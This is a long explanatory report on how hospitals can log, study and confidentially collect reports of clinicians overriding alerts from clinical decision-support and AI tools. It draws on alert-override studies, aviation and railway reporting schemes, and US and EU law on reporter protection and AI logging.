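An override can be appropriate even when the reason entered for it is poor. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. Nearly 80 percent of all alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose of warfarin could set off several of them without having anything to explain. The menu was also badly suited to finding faults, because most options recorded who had reviewed or approved the override and none let a doctor report that the alert was wrong.

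Samal and colleagues used a more informative menu, with options such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and "will discuss with patient". A hospital can check answers like these against the patient's record, as Slight and colleagues did with prescribers' promises to monitor patients.

But this alert appeared as soon as doctors opened the patient's chart, and they could not get past it without responding. One doctor typed a complaint in capitals that it was stopping them from starting the visit. Doctors chose "remind me next visit", the only way to dismiss the alert without giving a reason, for 14.6 percent of the alerts, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some used it as a workaround. In four cases doctors seem to have ordered a drug by mistake. One patient found a blood-pressure drug on their medication list that they had never taken.

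For the sepsis warning, useful menu options would include "already treating", "signs explained by surgery", "not my patient" and "closed without reading". The hospital could show the menu for one warning in 20, which would take far less time and still reveal the common reasons. Few doctors will admit to closing a warning unread if their manager can see the answer.

### Comments that exposed broken rules

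A hospital needs a reason for nearly every override if it wants to explain them all, but a few honest comments may be enough if it only wants to find faults in the system.

Aaron and colleagues read comments that clinicians at Partners HealthCare in Boston had typed when overriding alerts between May 2015 and March 2017. In that period 282 rules were active, meaning they showed at least one alert, and 120 of these had ten or more comments. The researchers checked up to 50 comments for each of the 120 against patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed a rule as broken if even one alert had fired contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if the logic had ignored an important fact in a patient's chart. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, together 26.6 percent of the active rules.

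Since one bad alert was enough, this figure does not measure how often the rules misfired. It is also a minimum, because the researchers did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

Many of the comments identified the fault. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were not on one, and a clinician replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the software's drug list put it in a separate class that the rule did not check. Another rule triggered alerts for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, even if they used it only as eye drops. After staff corrected the potassium rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

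The group had 36,369 comments on the 120 rules, so the researchers tested three ways of ranking the rules for investigation. They first ranked the rules by the number of comments per alert. They then listed words and punctuation that suggested annoyance or a fault, and ranked the rules by the share of comments containing any of them. For the third ranking, they used a Naïve Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each category. A researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, the program labelled the rest, and the researchers ranked the rules by the share of comments labelled worth investigating.

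| Ranking | Malfunctioning rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| List of annoyed words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |
| Random order | about 12 | 0.5 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Ranking rules by their number of comments did no better than chance, probably because clinicians often use the comment field to note facts about the patient. Annoyance in the comments was a much better sign of a malfunctioning rule. The classifier did slightly better than the word list but needed far more preparation. The hospital group decided instead to have staff read every comment daily, with those expressing annoyance highlighted.

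Both methods may do worse elsewhere, because the researchers developed the word list on the same comments they used to test it, and the person who labelled comments for the classifier also investigated the rules. Liu, McCoy and colleagues have since used a large language model to summarise override comments (*Why do users override alerts?*, 2024).

### Comment fields and feedback buttons

Rubins and colleagues compared comment fields with feedback buttons at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Users left 623,270 override comments and 2,639 feedback comments. (The abstract gives the study period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41 months.) The two sites displayed about 47 million alerts, so users left roughly one feedback comment per 18,000 alerts.

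The button showed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face, and clicking one opened a form. The software attached the details of the alert and the patient encounter, so the user only had to type a comment. The team received the comment by email at once and could reply within minutes. They learned of the faulty antidepressant alert this way, well before the help desk passed on the same complaint. Clicks on a frowning face with no comment were useless, because nobody could tell what had annoyed the user.

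Override comments were more plentiful but slower and harder to use. The team received them the next day, and many were not about the alert. Some clinicians wrote messages such as "please discuss with patient", apparently intended for the MRI staff, who never received them. Others typed their passwords into the field, and the team had to build a filter to remove the passwords. Still, one comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led the team to another list that omitted carvedilol. After the team corrected the list, that alert fired 97 percent less often.

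The team at Mass General Brigham spent about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to another half hour checking individual cases. A smaller hospital might not be able to spare the staff.

The Boston and Nashville results come from rule-based alerts. Rubins and colleagues left out predictive models because neither site had yet built equivalent feedback tools for them. Some of the faults would affect learned models too, since a word in place of a number can also corrupt a model's score. But a learned model has no stated rule to check an alert against. If a doctor comments that the patient has just had surgery, the model may still have worked as designed. The hospital would need many such comments, together with the patients' outcomes, to show that the threshold was wrong for surgical patients.

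### How airlines ask the crew

Airlines have a similar problem, because flight recorders show that an aircraft descended too fast but not why the crew let it. In flight-data monitoring, the airline downloads the recordings after routine flights, and software flags any measurement outside set limits. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, only one person can see the date, flight number and other details that would identify the crew. This "gatekeeper" represents the pilots, usually through their union, and can contact the crew, ask what happened and pass on the explanation without their names.

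In the United States these programmes are voluntary, and airlines share de-identified, aggregated data with the regulator under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). Britain requires them for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg, and the UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires them to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. The regulator's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, calls for a written procedure, signed by both management and a crew representative, to prevent disclosure of the crew's identity. It also advises airlines to keep the full data only until they have reviewed and acted on them, and a reduced set after that.

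A hospital could appoint a gatekeeper for its override log, perhaps a senior doctor or pharmacist chosen by the staff. Analysts would see user codes, and only the gatekeeper would hold the list matching codes to names. Suppose the analysts noticed that users on surgical wards were closing sepsis warnings within two seconds. The gatekeeper could call several of those users, ask what they had seen and what else they were doing, and give the analysts their answers without names.

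A hospital would need to change the arrangement somewhat. It has far too many overrides to ask about each one, so the gatekeeper would have to work from samples or from clusters that statistical monitoring picks out. The gatekeeper should call doctors within days, while they still remember. Removing a doctor's name from the log would not hide her identity if analysts can open the patient's chart, where her name appears beside every order. The gatekeeper would have to check the charts for the analysts or give them edited extracts.

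### The surveillance objection

A log that shows who closed which warning, and how fast, can also be used to supervise staff. A manager could rank doctors by override rate or question anyone who closes warnings quickly. Pilots raised the same fear about flight recorders. The opening post of *Requirement for Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, a thread on an aviators' forum, insists that FDM is not a "Spy in the cockpit".

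Recording overrides automatically raises concerns about safety as well as privacy. Doctors who believe that managers are judging them by their override rates can lower those rates by accepting more warnings, including false ones. Patients would then get treatment they do not need, while the log would show better compliance. The hospital would have encouraged automation bias and made its log less reliable as evidence.

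Hospital software already records the clicks, but the hospital collected those data to care for patients, and staff can reasonably object when it uses them for something else. The existing records are therefore a weak argument that a reporting scheme adds little surveillance.

Finding faults in a system rarely requires names. For their study, Aaron and colleagues extracted only the rule's number and description, the date and the comment, and that was enough to start the investigation of 75 faulty rules. A hospital can analyse overrides by alert, ward and patient group without producing a table of individual doctors.

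Some questions require a way to tell users apart. Slight and colleagues needed one to study the users who overrode most often, and a hospital may need to know whether a problem involves one new doctor or the whole ward. User codes and a gatekeeper deal with most such cases. Keeping identities secret is harder when a team wants to reply to users. The feedback emails in Rubins and colleagues' study carried the user's name, which allowed the team to reply, and users were often grateful for the answer. A hospital that copies the button should tell people who will see their names.

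The airlines' main answer is an agreement. The *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes trust between management and the monitored crews as the foundation of the programme. A hospital's agreement could bar managers from using the log in appraisals, limit who may read it and set a date for deleting it. These replies justify keeping a log under such an agreement, but not giving managers a display of each doctor's overrides. The agreement can't guarantee secrecy, because a court may order the hospital to hand over the log.

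### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires "high-risk" systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. But the full text, *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets minimum contents for these records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, it does not specifically require a record of overrides, the reasons for them or what the user saw. The aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a practical guide to the article, goes further and recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and users' changes.

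*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, says that the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system. It does not require anyone to record overrides.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that disciplined doctors simply for overriding a model would have trouble showing that they had that authority. An organisation must suspend its use of a system and tell the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system is a risk even when staff follow the instructions. A pattern of overrides could supply such a reason. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk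 system on them in the workplace, but the article does not require their consent.

The same article requires organisations to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to learn the outcome. In the English X-ray trial, patients whose X-rays both the model and the radiologist had marked as normal typically waited about that long for a diagnosis of lung cancer. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose many of these records before it learned of the diagnosis.

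None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to a sepsis model.

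Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an older model for years without any duty under the Act to log the model's warnings.

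## How a confidential reporting channel works

The doctor in the sepsis case probably won't report that she closed the warning unread unless she trusts whoever receives the report. The best-known channel designed to earn that kind of trust is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that all 92 people on board died, and that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was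 no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

### From the form to the public database

Anyone involved in aviation can send a report. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and private pilots sent 69 percent of them, flight attendants 15 percent, and controllers, mechanics and dispatchers about 3 percent each. Hooey lists near collisions, confusing airport signs and over-reliance on automation among the suitable topics. A pilot can therefore report having followed a system that was wrong. A hospital form headed "Report an override" would discourage reports of this kind.

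The FAA launched the programme in April 1975 but soon decided it would work better if NASA received and analysed the reports. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their certificates. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for the reports or any other information that might identify the people involved, and NASA will not release any of this. The FAA says NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

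Wei and Heim mention another reason to keep regulators out. A regulator may prefer not to invite reports that reflect badly on its own work. A hospital committee that bought a sepsis model could be similarly reluctant to hear about the model's faults.

Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached. It tells people on the form not to use it to report crimes or accidents. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can correct it.

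The analysts assign every report to a broad category and combine reports of the same event, so a pilot's account and a controller's account share one record. They then choose some reports for full analysis. In 2023 NASA received 106,087 reports, about 408 every working day, which was too many to study them all in depth.

The top of the form has a strip with the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers, so an analyst who needs more detail can call the reporter for a limited time. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. Nobody at NASA can then find out who sent it. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes these confidential reports as "ultimately, anonymous".

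Removing names is often not enough to hide the reporter. NASA's *Confidentiality*, which describes a similar scheme for railways, gives a made-up example in which an employee writes that train 123 left NASA Ames for Kennedy Space Center and entered a 30 mph zone at 32 mph. In the edited version, train A leaves station X for station Y, letters replace the speeds, and a note in brackets says that the train was 2 mph too fast, so readers learn the size of the error without being able to identify the train.

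An analyst could edit the sepsis report the same way, to say that a junior doctor closed a warning at night and a nurse recognised the illness about an hour later. The analyst would have to remove the exact time, because anyone with access to the hospital's log could use that time to identify the doctor.

NASA keeps a searchable public database of the edited reports it has analysed and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter. It also alerts organisations that can correct a hazard, but it can't order them to do so. By the end of 2023 it had issued 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

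### The terms of the immunity

The FAA offers two protections to people who file reports. One is a federal regulation that forbids the agency to use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in enforcement, unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

The ban doesn't help a pilot whose violation the FAA discovers in another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft stray. For such cases the FAA offers a waiver of penalties. It may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

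- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The person proves that they delivered or mailed a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

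The pilot can use the returned strip to prove that they reported in time. Pilots can file any number of reports, but one who avoids a penalty through the waiver may not qualify again for five years, because the FAA can still record a finding of violation.

The waiver is also legally weaker than the ban. It appears in an advisory circular, which by its own terms does not have the force of law. The waiver covers fines and suspensions but does not mention revocation, and it does not protect pilots from discipline by their own airlines.

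A hospital would need both protections, because its log already contains the override. The wording of the deadline is also useful, because a doctor who sent a patient home on the basis of a low sepsis score may learn weeks later that the score was wrong. A deadline that ran only from the decision would already have passed.

### Four channels compared

American railways modelled the Confidential Close Call Reporting System on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Few railways had joined by 2022, but all the largest freight railways committed to it in March 2023.

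The second is a recommendation in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance advises hospitals to report AI safety events to an independent organisation, such as a patient safety organisation (PSO). PSOs are listed by the federal government and collect confidential reports from health-care providers.

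The third belongs to ECRI, a nonprofit that has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its network to cover errors by AI tools.

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, and the table applies these to the four channels.

| Dimension | ASRS | Railway close calls | Hospital guidance | ECRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning | Learning | Learning |
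| Sender and recipient | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Railway employees, to NASA | Hospitals, to a PSO or similar body | Clinicians and hospitals, to ECRI |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety, including biased outputs | Safety |
| How far the danger had developed | Hazards and near misses | Hazards, near misses and slight damage | Near misses and harm | Hazards, near misses and harm |
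| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until the analysis ends | NASA, until the analysis ends | Confidential; identifying details removed | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Alerts, database, newsletter | A local team proposes corrections | Hospitals share what they learn | Investigation, reply, hazard reports |

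The channels are all voluntary and share a goal. They differ in who receives the report, how long the recipient knows the reporter's identity, and what the reporter hears afterwards. The framework has no separate dimension for what the reporter is promised, although that may be the first thing the doctor wants to know.

### The recipient

A recipient further from the workplace is easier to trust but knows less about it. The railway scheme therefore uses two recipients. NASA receives the original report, removes the identifying details and passes the rest to a peer review team at the railway.

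The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes these teams at a large freight railway, which set one up at each of three terminals. Each team had four union representatives, a manager, a government inspector and a member of the safety department. The members' knowledge of the local tracks helped them find causes even when reports lacked detail.

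The same teams rarely looked beyond their own terminals. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended the correction there. A team reviewing sepsis warnings on one surgical ward could easily make the same mistake.

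The hospital guidance also combines local and outside recipients. It recommends that hospitals record AI events in their own incident systems, then send de-identified details to a PSO or another existing channel, where analysts can look for patterns across institutions. If the tool is a regulated medical device, hospitals should also report to the Food and Drug Administration.

This part of the guidance covers near misses and harm, so it would include the tenth sepsis warning but probably not the nine correct dismissals before it. The dismissals fit better under a separate recommendation that hospitals create a process for reporting ongoing errors to their leaders and the vendor.

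An organisation that has to run its own channel can still separate it from the people who discipline staff. *Guidance for Implementing or Improving Voluntary Safety Reporting at the State Level* (2025), from SM ICG, a group of aviation authorities, recommends a unit that works independently of other departments from the moment it collects a report. It also advises authorities to check what outsiders could obtain under freedom-of-information law. The FAA's October 2026 order, which Ryan reported, exempts certain safety information from public requests.

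### The promise to the reporter

In the railway program, unlike in ASRS, the employer also promises not to punish people who report. Norfolk Southern, two unions and the federal regulator signed SMART-TD's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). The railway promises not to discipline an employee, even with a written warning, over an event the employee reports if NASA accepts the report. The regulator promises not to take civil enforcement action against the employee or the railway.

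The employee must report within 48 hours. NASA rejects reports of injuries, accidents above a damage threshold, identifiable releases of hazardous material, wilful violations and crimes. An employee who caused the event by using a phone or other electronic device without authorisation gets no protection either.

How Norfolk Southern treats events that management already knows about is especially relevant to AI. The promise does not cover a violation that a manager watches happen. It also excludes some events in which positive train control, a system that can brake a train automatically, intervenes and management receives a notification. It does cover events that the railway discovers later by reviewing data from the train's recorder.

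A hospital that copies the railway agreement needs to settle in writing, before anyone reports, whether a logged override counts as a notification to management. The promise would cover almost no overrides if every logged one counted, but it would cover most of them if the hospital treated the log like a train's recorder.

Under the agreement, the railway can't use any part of a report to discipline the reporter or another employee named in it, even if NASA rejects the report. The reporter also can't appear as a witness in an investigation of a colleague who did not report. The peer review team, which includes union members, decides whether an exclusion applies.

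A reporting channel may protect some reporters more than others. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Reporting a Close Call*, managers can report confidentially but have no protection from discipline. Norfolk Southern's agreement covers union-represented trainees and probationary employees. A hospital would have to decide whether to cover trainees, agency nurses and contractors.

Neither health-care channel offers a comparable promise. ECRI promises confidentiality but does not control what a hospital does to its own staff. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI ask for "blinded" reports, which protect patients' privacy and hide the hospital's identity, but they do not ask hospitals to promise not to discipline reporters. A hospital that follows this guidance still has to add that promise itself.

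### Anonymity and follow-up questions

Anonymous reporting protects the doctor even if the recipient breaks its word, but nobody can call her for details if she writes only "Closed a sepsis alert, patient had sepsis." *National Confidential Reporting Schemes* calls this the main drawback of anonymous reports, and adds that people can use them for purposes other than safety. SM ICG still recommends offering anonymous reporting and considers it particularly important where the law does not protect reporters' identities.

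A confidential channel allows follow-up questions, but the reporter may refuse to answer them. At Norfolk Southern, NASA may reject a report that lacks information if the employee refuses its call. In the freight-railway evaluation, team members said reports often contained too little detail to analyze easily, and the evaluators thought employees' distrust of the scheme might be one cause.

Confidentiality is also hard to keep in a small group. Under the Norfolk Southern agreement, NASA must protect details that would clearly narrow a report's possible authors to fewer than three people. If it can't hide the reporter's identity, it does not pass the report to the peer review team. On a night shift with one surgical doctor, such a rule could keep the sepsis report from the people who could change the warning. The recipient could instead hold the report until similar ones arrived from other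 wards and describe them together, but this would delay the correction.

The recipient must also decide when to destroy the link between the report and the reporter. ASRS does so soon after analyzing the report, which leaves little for anyone to leak. But if a railway employee facing discipline has lost the returned strip, NASA can't guarantee a replacement, because it no longer knows who filed the report.

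The important questions about an AI-assisted decision may arise months later, for example when a missed cancer is discovered. If the hospital keeps the reporter's name until then, it can ask her about the case, but a manager or a court also has longer to demand the name. Alternatively, the hospital can give an anonymous reporter a random code that lets her read and answer questions online. This avoids storing her name but depends on her checking for questions.

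### What the reporter hears back

People are more likely to report if they believe their report will have an effect. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, a representative of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists this belief among the influences on reporting, along with fairness, confidentiality, the behaviour of local leaders and the effort reporting takes.

ECRI gives the most direct feedback of the four channels. Its clinical and engineering experts investigate every report, and ECRI sends the findings to the person who submitted it. If the experts identify a risk, ECRI also issues a hazard report with recommendations for manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators.

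After ASRS returns the identification strip, it can't tell reporters personally about later corrections because it no longer knows who they are. They can look for their own case in its newsletter and database, which also reach other people who might face the same hazard. A hospital that wants to reply personally has to keep the reporter's contact details until it has an outcome to share, or use a code like the one described above.

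Feedback has been a weak point of the railway scheme. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the regulator and NASA did not follow leading practice in communicating the scheme's safety information to the industry. In the freight-railway pilot, the teams issued newsletters and met employees to explain the corrections they had made, but many employees remained wary. The pilot was due to last only 12 months, and the railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators concluded that trust grows as employees see that reporters are not disciplined and that reports lead to corrections.

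*National Confidential Reporting Schemes* notes that heavy use of an outside channel may indicate a deficient safety culture in the organisation. If doctors report problems with a sepsis model to ECRI but not to their own hospital, the hospital should find out why.

### A sample form

SM ICG recommends forms that offer as many ready-made choices as possible, leave enough space for a narrative and invite suggestions for improvement. The ASRS form similarly has tick boxes for the circumstances and a large space for the narrative. Charlie Billings, who helped found the system, argued that the value of incident reports lies in studying the narratives rather than in counting events.

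The sample below adapts this layout to an override or an ignored warning, using the sepsis case as an example. The user completes the first eight fields, which should take a few minutes, and the investigator completes the rest.

| Field | Completed by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone still at risk? If so, call the ward before continuing | User | No |
| Name and telephone number, on a detachable strip | User | Returned to the reporter after the reply |
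| Date and shift | User | 14 May, night |
| System, and what it showed or failed to show | User | Sepsis warning |
| What you did: disagreed and went ahead; closed it unread; did not see it; followed it and now doubt it | User | Closed it unread |
| What happened, and what you knew at the time | User | "Tenth this week. The other nine had just had surgery. A nurse noticed an hour later." |
| What else was happening | User | Alone on the ward; two other alarms |
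| What would have helped | User | "Fewer warnings after surgery" |
| Event number, version, score and threshold | Investigator | 20417; model 3.2; 0.71 against 0.60 |
| Time between display and response | Investigator | 2 seconds |
| Whether the system was right, and the evidence | Investigator | Yes; chart review on day 3 |
| Outcome, and what could have happened | Investigator | Patient recovered; a longer delay could have been fatal |
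| Similar events in the log and other reports | Investigator | Nine false warnings on the same ward that week |
| Whether the promise of no discipline applies | Investigator, with a staff representative | Yes |
| Details removed before sharing | Investigator | Name, event number, date, exact time, ward |
| Action taken, and reply to the reporter | Investigator | Threshold under review; reply sent |

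The form doesn't ask the user whether the override was appropriate, because she may not know what later happened to the patient and the question would prompt her to defend herself. It also doesn't ask for the model's version or threshold, which she probably never saw. The option "followed it and now doubt it" lets her report a case of automation bias.

The investigator has to find the event in the log, and the log entry leads to the user's code. The person who received the confidential report, or a gatekeeper like the one airlines use for flight data, should therefore do this search. That person can copy the score, the threshold and the response time into the form, then remove the event number and the exact time before anyone else on the review team sees the form.

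## Legal protection for reporters and its limits

A hospital's promise not to discipline staff binds only the hospital. If the tenth sepsis patient had died, the family could still have sued and a prosecutor could have brought charges. Anyone who reports an override therefore faces three risks: discipline by the employer, a civil suit for compensation, and criminal prosecution. A rule that removes one may leave the others in place.

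An employer can remove the threat of discipline with a written promise, and some laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting. Stopping a patient's lawyer from demanding the report as evidence takes more than a promise. It requires a privilege, which is a legal right to keep material out of court. Prosecution is the hardest threat to remove. The main American law on hospital safety reports and the European law on aviation reports both make exceptions for criminal cases, and the FAA's waiver for pilots excludes criminal offences.

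### The American privilege for safety reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, protects "patient safety work product". This covers reports and analyses that a health-care provider prepares for a patient safety organisation (PSO) and sends to it, as well as the PSO's own work. It also covers the deliberations of the provider's "patient safety evaluation system", which collects and analyses information for a PSO.

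The Act gives its strongest protection against civil suits. A patient's lawyer can't obtain protected material through a subpoena or discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. State licensing boards can't use the material against a doctor, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material that identifies a person faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure.

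The protection against employers is narrower. A hospital may not dismiss someone, deny her a promotion or damage her professional credentials because she reported in good faith, either to a PSO or to the hospital for forwarding to one. If it does, she can sue for reinstatement and back pay. But the rule covers only the act of reporting. A hospital that dismissed the doctor because its log showed that she closed a warning after two seconds could argue that it was punishing the override, not the report. Only a promise from the hospital not to punish overrides can protect her in that case.

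In a criminal case, a judge can release a protected report only after examining it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a criminal act, that it is material to the case and that the evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The Act applies only to health care. A bank or a child-welfare agency that invited reports of overrides would get no privilege from it.

### Why an override log may fall outside the Act

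The Act does not protect a patient's medical record or any other "original patient or provider record". It also does not protect information that a provider collects or keeps separately from its patient safety evaluation system, even if the provider sends a copy to a PSO. Hospital software records closed warnings in the ordinary course of care, so a court would probably find the override log unprotected.

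When Congress passed the Act, the law firm Crowell & Moring commented that it was unclear how providers should distinguish "separate" information from protected material.

Because of this exclusion, the same admission may be protected in one place and open to a court in another. If the doctor picks "closed without reading" from a menu of reason codes, her answer goes into the hospital's ordinary records, and the family's lawyer can probably get it. If she writes the same words in a report for a PSO, they are privileged. A hospital that wants staff to choose reason codes candidly should explain this to them. It could also limit the menu to clinical reasons, such as "already treating", and ask about unread warnings only in the confidential report.

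Legal protection can also depend on who receives the report. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI mention reporting to PSOs, to the Joint Commission's own process for serious events, and to a planned registry of health AI. A report that goes only to a registry outside the PSO system may not be privileged. A version that identifies nobody also loses its protection when a hospital releases it.

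### Occurrence reports in European aviation

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 protects mandatory and voluntary reports of aviation "occurrences", its term for safety-related events. Authorities and organisations may use the information only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to attribute blame or liability.

Under the EU aviation regulation, an airline may not penalise employees or contractors because of what a report discloses, whether they filed it or are only mentioned in it. The American rule is narrower, protecting people only from punishment for having reported. The EU regulation also requires each organisation to consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture. Every member state must name a body to which employees can complain, whereas an American hospital worker has to go to court.

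These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

| Threat | American health care, 2005 Act | European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline by the employer | The employer may not punish someone for reporting in good faith | The employer may not use the reported information against the reporter or anyone mentioned |
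| Civil suit | The report stays out of court, but the patient's record and probably the override log do not | Organisations may not use reports to attribute liability; countries may add protection in civil proceedings |
| Criminal prosecution | A judge can release the report if it meets strict conditions | National criminal law takes precedence |

Subject to their criminal law, member states must not start proceedings over inadvertent violations that authorities know about only from a report. Like the FAA's ban on using reports, this rule does not protect the reporter if the authorities also find the event in an automatic log. The regulation applies only to aviation, so a European hospital would have to write similar terms into its own rules unless national law already provided them.

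### AI logs in European product liability claims

Reporters in Europe also have to consider new rules that make technical records easier to obtain in court. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December as the deadline for implementing it in national law. A sepsis model already on the market by then will generally remain under the older rules.

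A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider confidentiality and the interests of third parties, who could include the doctor. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this.

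The article on disclosure makes no exception for safety reports. If a patient's family sued the maker of a sepsis model, the maker might have to hand over the model's scores, its version records and any complaints doctors had sent through a feedback button. Some makers may therefore prefer not to invite complaints. But a maker that already has complaints could be worse off withholding them than disclosing them.

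The hospital would not normally be a defendant under the directive, but it could be if it had built the model for its own use or substantially modified one it bought. Otherwise, national law decides whether the family can get the hospital's override log.

A doctor's override does not necessarily reduce what the maker owes. If a defect and another person's act or omission both contributed to the harm, the maker remains fully liable to the patient, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the other person. Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. A family could argue that a warning that is usually false is defective because doctors will predictably stop reading it.

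A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum in the AI Act, may destroy evidence that either side needs to establish whether the model failed or gave a correct warning that the doctor closed.

### How mock jurors judge people who reject AI advice

An override log hurts a doctor's defence most if jurors think rejecting a correct warning is worse than missing the illness without one. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which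 delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system either had or had not found the abnormality, and some participants also learned the system's error rate. The results for the brain bleed included these:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
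|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it | Nearly 75% |
| Both missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong | About 33% |

A correct AI finding hurt the radiologist much more than an incorrect one helped. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and says that learning its error rates made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. An override log could therefore help the doctor in the sepsis case by showing that the previous nine warnings were false, though she may still fear it. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52 percent of breast-imaging specialists named lawsuits as a source of stress, and notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the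 images.

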